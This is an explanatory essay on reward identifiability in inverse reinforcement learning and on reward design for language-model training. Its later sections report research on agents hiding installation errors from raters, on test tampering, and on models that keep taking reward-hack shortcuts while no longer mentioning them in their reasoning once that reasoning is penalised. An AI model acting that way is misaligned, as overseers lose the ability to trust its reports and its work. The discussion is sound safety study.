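People usually infer a reward, instead of copying the expert, because they expect conditions to change. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) asked which inferred rewards would still work with new transition probabilities. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of possible dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of the dynamics in the set.

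Their counterexample has three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Every action in A or B leads back to S. The true reward is 1 for being in A, −1 for being in B and 0 for being in S. An observer might instead infer a reward of 1 for taking action a in S, −1 for taking action b in S, and 0 for everything else. This is the true reward after shaping with potentials of 0, 1 and −1 for S, A and B, so it explains the behaviour equally well. The counterexample then swaps the effects of the two actions.

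| Dynamics | Action in S | True reward per round trip | Inferred reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | 1 | 1 |
| Original | b | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped | a | −1 | 1 |
| Swapped | b | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the inferred reward keeps taking action a and visits B forever.

Their Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which this can't happen. The true and learned rewards must both depend only on the state and lead to the same policy in the training environment. The environment must also be "decomposable", meaning that every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics.

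The three-state example isn't decomposable, because no state can lead to both S and A. Adding 1 to the reward in S and subtracting 1 in A and B doesn't change the agent's behaviour, since it always alternates between S and one of the others. But if a later environment let the agent wait, the altered reward would make it wait in S instead of A.

The converse, Theorem 5.2, is that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state. This is true only if the true reward also depends only on the state, which Fu and colleagues assume in their appendix. A true reward that depends on the action would be a counterexample, because it has the same optimal policy as itself under any dynamics and is therefore disentangled.

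Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy together with a classifier that tries to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

D = exp f(s,a,s') / [exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)], where f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The policy receives ln D − ln(1 − D) as its reward, which pushes it towards steps that look like the expert's. When the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's, D is one half and f equals ln π(a|s), which is the action's advantage (its value minus the value of the state). The function g is the reward to keep, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. If g could depend on the action, it could absorb the whole advantage, and an agent trained on g in another environment would only imitate the expert.

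Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant, and this reward led to the best policy under new transition probabilities. The version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random choice after the change. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the first version consistently reached the goal.

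They also trained a four-legged simulated robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward averaged 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the original robot by GAIL, a method that imitates without recovering a reward, scored −58.8. An earlier IRL method scored about −44 whether or not its reward included actions, so leaving out the action isn't enough by itself to make a reward work on the altered robot.

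Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, fitted a state-only reward by making the expert's actions as probable as possible. On the same robot task, their reward led to a score of 187.69, compared with 320.15 for the true reward. They didn't test a version with actions on this task, so the improvement over AIRL is little evidence for or against leaving the action out of the reward. On five tasks where the environment didn't change, the state-only version did better on two and the version with actions did better on three. Leaving out the action therefore did little harm on those tasks.

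### Corrections to the theory

The proof of Theorem 5.1 has a gap when transitions are random. If two state rewards lead to the same policy, their difference must have the form γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s), and the average of f over the next states must be the same for every action. The next step in the proof is that f itself is the same for every possible next state. This follows when each action has only one outcome, but when outcomes are random, f can have the same average for every action and still differ between next states.

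For example, suppose there are three states, called left, middle and right. In every state, one action leads to the middle, and a second leads to the left or the right with equal probability. All three states are linked, so the environment is decomposable. Adding 10 to the reward on the left and subtracting 10 on the right doesn't change the expert's behaviour, because the changes cancel on average when the expert takes the second action. No amount of data can therefore show whether these changes are part of the true reward. If the second action later leads to the left 60% of the time, the changes add 2 to its average reward.

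Kang gives the condition that rules this out, called completeness, which holds when constants are the only functions of the state whose average over next states is the same for every action. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check it by listing the differences P(·|s,a) − P(·|s,b) for every state and pair of actions. With |S| states, |S| − 1 of these vectors must be linearly independent. The coin example needs two independent vectors but has only one, (0.5, −1, 0.5). The warehouse example has two, so it meets the condition.

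For AIRL itself, Kang's list of conditions is stricter than the one in Theorem 5.1:

- The true reward, g and h depend only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Every state can occur as a next state, and all states are linked.
- Training reaches the exact optimum, where the policy matches the expert and the classifier can't tell them apart.

Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant. Transitions have to be deterministic because f must equal ln π(a|s), which doesn't depend on the next state s', whereas γh(s') does. If transitions are random, an exact solution may not exist. Replacing h(s') with its average under a learned transition model removes this problem, but the completeness condition still has to hold.

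Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already criticised decomposability as too restrictive and hard to verify. They instead require P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that AIRL's failures come from the learning algorithm used with it. They recommend PPO for inferring the reward and soft actor-critic for training on it in the new environment.

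Their condition isn't sufficient, though, because averaging over the expert's actions removes the comparison between actions, which is the only source of information about the reward. In the coin example, all three rows of P are the same, so P − I has rank 2, as required, but the amount added on the left and subtracted on the right remains unknown. Their argument also applies only as γ approaches 1, whereas the coin example works for any γ. The completeness condition is therefore the one to check. The recommended pair of algorithms may still be a good choice, but experiments would have to show that.

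### What a state-only reward leaves out

A state-only reward can't represent a real dislike of an action, as the warehouse shows. The best manager orders 2 items at stock 0 and nothing at stock 1. This means the manager prefers having 2 items on the shelf after the delivery to having 1 when the stock is 0, but prefers 1 to 2 when the stock is 1. The next morning's stock depends only on the number of items on the shelf after the delivery. If the reward depended only on the stock, both decisions would compare the same two futures, so the manager couldn't prefer 2 in one case and 1 in the other.

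The fixed charge of 4 for placing an order explains this. At stock 0, ordering 2 items instead of 1 is worth about 2.1 more, because the manager pays the charge either way. At stock 1, ordering 1 item instead of none is worth about 1.9 less, because the manager pays the charge only if he orders. The two differences, +2.1 and −1.9, are exactly 4 apart. A program that fits a state-only reward would have to treat this pattern as noise, and its reward would lead to bad ordering decisions in a warehouse with different demand, even though the warehouse passes the completeness test.

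Adding the last order to the state would let a state reward penalise it. But the warehouse would then have 9 states, and the completeness condition would need 8 independent comparisons between actions, when there are still only three.

### Rewards on actions and transitions in a new environment

Including the action lets the reward represent the charge, but behaviour then no longer determines the potentials. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards on states and actions when the expert may also have to respect limits on certain costs. They show that, under mild conditions which the noisy model above meets, the expert's behaviour must determine the reward up to a constant if all rewards that fit the expert are to give the same behaviour as one another under all nearby transition probabilities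 and all possible limits. The expert's behaviour never determines the reward up to a constant if there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of state and action.

Limits on the expert's behaviour make the problem worse. In one of their examples, two actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and the expert may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, the expert would take it 88% of the time. An observer who ignores the limit infers a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, instead of 2. An observer who knows about the limit learns only that the difference is at least 1.1, because an expert already at the limit would behave the same way for any larger difference.

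Their remedy is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features, chosen so that no combination of them looks like shaping or like one of the limited costs. Suppose the owner knows the price of an item, the demand probabilities and how noisy the manager's choices are, but not the fixed charge, the cost per item or the storage charge. No combination of the features for these three unknowns amounts to shaping in the warehouse, so the manager's three observed differences are enough to recover them all. If the price were also unknown, the method would fail because three differences can't determine four unknowns.

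Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every state, which Kang calls an anchor action. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because its cost is known. With an anchor action a₀, the value of each state follows from

v(s) = r(s,a₀) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a₀) v(s') − ln π(a₀|s),

where everything except v is known. The choice probabilities then give the value of every other action, and subtracting the discounted future leaves its reward. In the warehouse, ordering nothing could be the anchor, with its averaged rewards of 0, 5 and 6. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for explaining the expert's behaviour. For use in a new environment, however, the anchor's rewards have to be correct, because a wrong guess amounts to choosing a wrong potential.

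Behaviour constrains a reward on transitions even less. *Partial Identifiability* measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, the largest possible. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, two rewards that fit the expert's behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

This holds even for a tiny change, because S'-redistribution can add arbitrarily large numbers. For an order of 2 at stock 0, it could add 1,000 when neither item sells and subtract 1,000 when both do. If the probabilities of these cases change from 0.25 each to 0.26 and 0.24, the average rises by 20, which is far more than any difference between orders in the real problem.

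Changing the discount factor has the same effect whenever actions influence the next state. A reward shaped for γ = 0.95 contains the term 0.95Φ(s') − Φ(s). An agent with γ = 0.9 would need 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) for the shaping terms to cancel over successive steps, so it receives an extra 0.05Φ(s') for each state it enters. Since Φ can be any function, this extra reward can favour any state.

These results describe the worst reward that fits the expert's behaviour, and a particular program may well find a better one. But the program's starting values or its preference for simple functions, rather than the expert's behaviour, then determine which of the fitting rewards it chooses.

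### What optimal actions reveal about the dynamics

In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) studies the reverse problem of how much an observer can infer about unknown transition probabilities from knowing every optimal action for every reward of a given form. Batra calls two sets of transition probabilities equivalent for a form of reward if they have the same optimal actions under every reward of that form.

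Batra gives an example of two models, P and Q, that state rewards can't distinguish. The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. The table gives the chance that the next state is 1 under each model. The third model, R, follows from Batra's formula below.

| Model | From state 0: a, b | From state 1: a, b | Gain of b over a in state 0 | Gain of b over a in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
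| P | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.18, 0.5 | 0.66, 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The gains are for γ = 0.5, r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Under P, action b is best in both states, so the value of state 1 exceeds that of state 0 by 1/(1 − 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6)), or about 0.95. In state 0, action b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.19. Under Q, the values differ by exactly 1 and b raises the chance by 0.1, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05.

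**State rewards** reveal the least, because they show which action is better but not by how much. In all three models, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1, so b is best when r(1) is higher than r(0), and a is best when it is lower. In general, two models are equivalent for state rewards exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of state rewards in both.

**State–action rewards** can measure the gain. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for taking action a in state 0, a becomes the best action there under Q, because 0.1 is more than 0.05. Under P, b remains best, because its gain is 0.19. But these rewards still can't separate P from R. In R, the actions have less influence on the next state, but the state lasts longer, and the two effects cancel. Batra proves that P and another model Q are equivalent for state–action rewards exactly when

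Q(·|s,a) = [P(·|s,a) + (1/γ) e_s (L − I)] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to 1. Here e_s is a row vector with 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere, and L converts the values under P into those under Q. If all probabilities are positive and every state has m actions, the models equivalent to P form a family with 1/m as many dimensions as the set of all models. With two actions, half the dimensions remain hidden.

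**Transition rewards** reveal almost all the transition probabilities. Suppose taking action a in state 0 earns 1 if the next state is 0 and −4 if it is 1, and every other reward is 0. The average reward for a is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 under P, −1 under Q and 0.1 under R, so a is as good as b under P, worse under Q and better under R. A similar test exists for any state with at least two actions. If a state has only one action, its transition probabilities can stay hidden only if rewarding visits to that state never affects which actions are best anywhere.

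Batra's results also help explain why state rewards transfer better. When an agent moves from P to Q, its policy stays optimal under any state reward, whereas it may need a new policy under a reward on actions. But a state reward can't express a preference that depends on the size of the gain, as the warehouse manager's does. The results assume optimal actions for every possible reward, and Batra leaves open how much a few rewards would reveal.

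### Which form to fit

If the dynamics and discount factor will stay the same, the observer can fit a reward on states and actions and ignore the free potentials. Direct imitation may be simpler if the aim is only to copy the expert's behaviour.

If the dynamics will change, the observer should first look for signs that the expert cares about actions. The clearest sign is a pair of states where the same futures are available but the expert chooses differently, as with stocks of 0 and 1. If the observer finds no such signs and the completeness condition holds, a state-only reward is the best choice. If the condition fails, data from an expert in a second environment can help. In the coin example, the choices of an expert who faces a biased coin reveal how much the left is worth compared with the right.

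If the reward does depend on the action, the observer has to supply some information, such as the rewards of an anchor action or a short list of features with unknown weights. A reward that depends on the next state requires even more outside knowledge. The owner should write down the known part, such as the price of each item sold, and infer only the few missing numbers. A change in the discount factor requires the same precautions as a change in the dynamics.

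Before using an inferred reward in a new environment, the observer can fit several rewards to the same data from different starting values, and train a policy on each in a simulator of that environment. If the rewards explain the expert equally well but lead to different policies, the data don't determine what to do there, and the owner has to provide more information. Agreement among the policies is weaker evidence that the data are sufficient, because the fitting program may return the same wrong reward every time.

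## Reward in language-model training

Developers of language models use both rewards they write as programs and rewards inferred from human choices. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. For an essay or advice, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a second model infers a reward from their choices. In both cases, the developer has to choose what the reward depends on.

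### Text as the state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual MDP for this process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. All the randomness comes from the policy, which draws each token from a probability distribution.

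The state contains all the earlier text, so a reward can depend on any of it and still be Markov. The state and action also determine the next state, so r(s,a,s') equals r(s,a) without any averaging over next states. A reward on the next state alone can express everything that r(s,a) can, because s' is s with a appended. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses this equivalence to write the reward as r(s') when the text is finished and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1.

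The drawback is the number of states. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so the network has to generalise from the texts it was trained on to new ones. The discount factor also matters more than usual at these lengths. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would be worth only 0.37 at the start, whereas γ = 1 gives long and short correct answers the same value.

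In another model, which *CPGD* (2025) calls the response-level MDP, the state is the prompt, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. If the only reward is a score for the finished answer, an answer has the same return in both models, so they rank policies the same way. But only the token-level model allows rewards before the answer is finished.

### Scoring the answer, the steps or the tokens

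*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines two common rewards, for a prompt x, reasoning steps z₁, z₂, … and a final answer y:

answer reward: R = 1 if a checker accepts y, and 0 otherwise

step reward: R = Σ_t r_t(x, z₁, …, z_t)

*OPPO* (2026) gives an ideal form of credit for a single token:

token credit: V(s') − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability that the current model will finish the text s with a correct answer. For a finished answer, V is the answer reward itself.

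A model is asked how much money a shop takes if it buys 3 boxes of 4 cups, breaks 2 cups and sells the rest for 5 each. The answer is 50, but the model makes a mistake in its second step and answers 45. For simplicity, each row of the table counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Text added | Chance of a correct answer afterwards | Answer reward | Step reward | Token credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
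| none yet | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| 3 × 4 = | 0.6 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 12 − 2 = | 0.7 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 9 × 5 = | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The answer reward indicates only that the answer was wrong. Tracing the error to the 9 requires comparing many answers. The step reward locates the mistake in the second step, but the developer has to define what makes a step correct. In the table, a step is correct if its result matches a reference solution. If the checker tested only the arithmetic on each line, 9 × 5 = 45 would also earn 1.

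The token credits show exactly where the mistake is. They add up to −0.6, the answer reward of 0 minus the initial chance of 0.6. Assigning credit this way is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so it leaves the best policies unchanged for any fixed V.

Any token reward that depends only on the text so far and adds up to the answer reward is a shaped version of the answer reward. Let Φ(s) be the total token reward so far minus the total answer reward so far. Each text can arise in only one way, so Φ is a function of the state, and it is 0 at the start and the end. The developer can therefore spread an answer's score over its tokens in any such way without changing which answers are best. Step rewards usually don't add up to the answer reward, so they can change the task. In the example, the wrong answer earns a step reward of 1, the same as an answer consisting only of the correct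 last line, 10 × 5 = 50.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes how VinePPO estimates V. The method stops at some point in the text, has the model write K continuations, and takes the fraction that end correctly. If the true chance of a correct ending is 0.7, an estimate from 10 continuations has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the credit of 0.1 for the 12. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 84 continuations at each position. The credit also changes as the model learns. If the model started checking its work, V would fall less after the 9.

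*Grad2Reward* (2026) avoids continuations by using a language model as a judge. It measures how strongly each token influenced the judge's decision and divides the judge's score among the tokens in proportion. Because the judge reads the whole answer first, an early token's share can depend on later tokens, so it isn't a function of the text so far. The shares still add up to the judge's score, but many algorithms update each token using only the rewards from that token onwards, which introduces bias if a later token can change the rewards for earlier ones.

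### Scores that depend on the policy or on other answers

RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each token, the penalty is

β ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

where π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, separate this into two parts. The term β ln π_ref(a|s) is an ordinary reward on the state and action. The other term, −β ln π(a|s), rewards the model for keeping its choices random, and it changes whenever the policy does.

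Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the current model also gives it 0.5, the penalty is 0. If training raises the current model's probability to 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1.8, or about 0.06. If training lowers it to 0.1, the penalty becomes a bonus of about 0.16. The text is the same in all three cases, so the penalty cannot be a function of the text alone, however much history that text includes.

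The objective itself stays fixed, however. For whole answers, the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

If the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and β = 0.5, the best policy answers correctly about 65% of the time. If the developer left out the part of the penalty that depends on the policy and kept only the fixed part, the optimization problem would change, and the best policy would always answer correctly.

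Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relationship to train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that

β ln[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s),

where V* is the optimal value including the penalty. The left-hand side is a token reward that can be calculated from the trained model, and the right-hand side is the original reward after potential-based shaping. People compared only finished answers to the same prompt, so their choices depend only on total rewards and can't determine how the reward is divided among tokens.

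Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) produces a score that depends on other answers. The program samples several answers to one prompt and gives every token in answer i the score

(R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Here is the score for the wrong answer about the cups in different groups of five:

| Correct answers in the group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score for every token of the wrong answer |
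|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | −1.22 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct 12 gets the same negative score as the 9. In a group with no correct answers, the model learns nothing from the answer reward.

In large groups, subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, but dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and the average update increases 2 arcsin √p instead of p. For example, a change to the model might raise accuracy on easy questions from 90% to 100% but lower it on an equal number of hard ones from 70% to 50%. Average accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%, but the training objective would rise, because the easy questions add 0.64 to the sum of 2 arcsin √p and the hard ones subtract only 0.41. Dividing by a different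 number for each prompt can therefore change which trade-off between prompts is best when one network has to answer them all.

### Do finer rewards help?

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared answer rewards with step rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using GRPO, sampling five answers per question. Their step reward was the fraction of steps that matched the worked solution, with a penalty for answers that had more than 1.5 times as many steps. They also tried weighted mixtures of the two rewards and checked the reasoning in 45 answers from some of the models.

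| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Correct, of 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, of 45 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 10 |

The step reward led to an accuracy 10 percentage points higher than the answer reward did. A likely reason is that it gives partial credit. Five wrong answers all have an answer reward of 0, but they may have step rewards of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which GRPO can use to rank them. The step reward also contains more information, because it uses the whole worked solution. The improvement can't have come from showing the model where its mistakes were, since the program averaged the step scores into one number and GRPO gave that number to every token.

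Palandye and colleagues describe the reasoning of the model trained only on steps as more valid, but their measurements contradict this, with 10 valid answers out of 45 for that model compared with 18. It also wrote the longest answers, and some repeated steps. The formula can reward repetition. The wrong answer about the cups scores 1/3, but writing "3 × 4 = 12" twice would raise the score to 2/4 if the checker accepts repeats, since four steps are too few to trigger the length penalty. The model trained on the mixture with 10% of the weight on the answer lost little accuracy and had the most valid reasoning.

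That result came from one small model on one set of problems, and other researchers have had less success. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments with many kinds of step reward, on three sizes of model and two data sets, and none worked. The designs varied in how they split the text into steps and in whether a language model, a set of rules or a measure of uncertainty scored each step. A plausible step reward for linear algebra was also very different from one for logical inference.

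*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports more positive results. It derives token rewards from a model trained to score steps and adds them to the answer reward. With all other settings the same, the gains were larger on harder benchmarks. Without new data, the token rewards also improved models whose progress on the answer reward had stalled.

An answer reward is a sensible default when the model gets some answers right in most groups. Finer rewards are worth trying when nearly all answers fail, or when answers are so long that one mistake is hard to find. A developer who uses them should still base part of the reward on the final answer, and check the reasoning as well as the accuracy.

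### Agents that use tools

An agent that runs code or searches the web also receives text it didn't write. Each tool's output becomes part of the state, and the agent's own tokens don't determine what that output will be. The next state is therefore uncertain, and r(s,a) may be an average over different outcomes.

The text also no longer describes the situation completely, because the agent may never open some of the files that affect its reward. Suppose a coding agent writes a function and earns 1 if the function passes tests the agent can't see, and 0 otherwise. In half of the projects, the tests include an empty list, which makes the function fail. Two runs with identical text can then earn different rewards, so the reward depends on a hidden state, as in a POMDP. A reward model trained only on the text would predict 0.5 for both.

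Developers often hide tests because an agent that could read them might write code that just returns the expected outputs. If the agent can change the tests, passing them is not evidence that the code works. Developers should therefore run the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, and save the test results and file versions along with the text.

Long tasks make an answer reward even less informative, since one score may cover dozens of tool calls. A natural unit for finer rewards is the turn, which consists of one message from the agent and the tool's reply. The total reward is then

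R = Σ_k r_k(h_k, a_k, o_k),

where h_k is the text before turn k, a_k is the agent's message and o_k is the reply. For example, the developer could reward each change in the number of tests passed. If the number goes from 2 to 5, then to 3, then to 8, the turn rewards are 3, −2 and 5. Rewarding only the increases would give 3, 0 and 5, and the agent could then earn more by repeatedly breaking and repairing its code. Even with both increases and decreases, the total is the final number of tests passed minus the initial one, so partial success still counts. If only full success should count, the potential has to return to 0 at the end.

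Continuations can also measure how much a turn helped, but they require more than the text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that even without tools, feeding a text back into a model can differ from resuming the original computation. The difference can be much larger when the agent uses tools. For example, if the agent deleted a file on turn 3, a continuation from turn 2 has to start with that file restored.

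GiGPO, a method from 2025, avoids extra continuations by comparing turns from attempts that have already finished. It finds situations that several attempts reached, such as the same web page, and compares what happened after each action. Suppose four attempts reach one page. Two follow a link and both succeed, while two start a new search and one succeeds. The average success rate is 0.75, so following the link scores above average and searching scores below it. GiGPO combines this comparison with a group score for the whole attempt. Comparing actions this way is fair only if earlier events don't affect the remaining reward. If one agent had already put the right item in its shopping basket, the same page would be a different state for that agent.

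### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who compare answers often don't see the web pages an agent read or the commands it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF learns in this case. A rater sees observations o of a sequence of states and forms a belief B(s⃗|o) about what the sequence s⃗ was. If the observations are fully determined by the states, RLHF learns the return as it appears to the rater,

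G_obs(s⃗) = Σ_s⃗' B(s⃗'|o) G(s⃗'),

where G is the true return, instead of G itself.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a second software package. It can also use a command that hides any error message. The rater sees only the log. The return is 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure, and 1 for stopping after the drivers. Suppose the second installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure, so the rater values this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

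| Behaviour | True expected return | Return as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install the second package and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install the second package and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. In the warehouse example, the manager had nothing to gain from the photograph because the state reward was averaged over a correct belief. Here, the rater's belief is wrong for an agent that always hides its errors. Lang and colleagues note that if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, the rater's estimate of the expected return would match its true value.

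A rater can also be too suspicious. In another example, the default log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so a doubtful rater may conclude that the agent never tried. RLHF can then favour a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare the policy RLHF prefers with the truly best policy when states determine observations. They prove that if each policy is suboptimal by the other's standard, the preferred policy must show what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making the rater overestimate the preferred policy more than the best one, and overjustification means giving up true return to make the rater underestimate it less than the best one.

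A developer who knows how raters form their beliefs can account for this in the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, and the adjustment fixed three of them. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had used a command that hides errors. Only the average value of these two outcomes could be inferred from the comparisons, so even a correct model of the rater wasn't enough to determine the value of each.

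Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that modelling a belief about every possible sequence of states is impractical, so they model beliefs about a few features instead. In an early experiment they cite, raters watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows what the raters believed, their approval can count as a reward for grasping. The proposal is so far theoretical, and the developer still needs a way to find out what raters believe.

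It may be simpler to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for their ratings after they have seen the outcome, since they are less uncertain about what has happened than about what will happen. This helps only if the outcome becomes visible, as in the installation example, where a user who tries to run the package will discover a hidden failure.

Raters can also misjudge an agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a rater who prefers the start of a difficult path because a perfect agent would do well on it, even though the trained agent will make mistakes later on. In a human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. Showing raters complete attempts instead of partial ones removes much of the need to guess how the agent will continue.

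### When the reward depends on the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is part of the state. If the reward also depends on this text, training can change the written reasoning without improving the model's behavior.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, in a small non-production training run where the reward also depended on the model's reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the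 model mentioned hacks about as often throughout. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often.

The 61% fall therefore greatly overstates any improvement. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801.

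To see how the extra input changes the best policy, suppose honest work passes the tests 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 1.

| What the penalty checks | Honest work | Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | Silent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| The submitted code, detecting half of shortcuts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the penalty depends on the model's reasoning, the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it there. If the penalty depends only on the code, honest work earns the most reward even when the detector is unreliable, and the model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find shortcuts and fix the tests that allowed them, as long as what they find doesn't become part of the reward.
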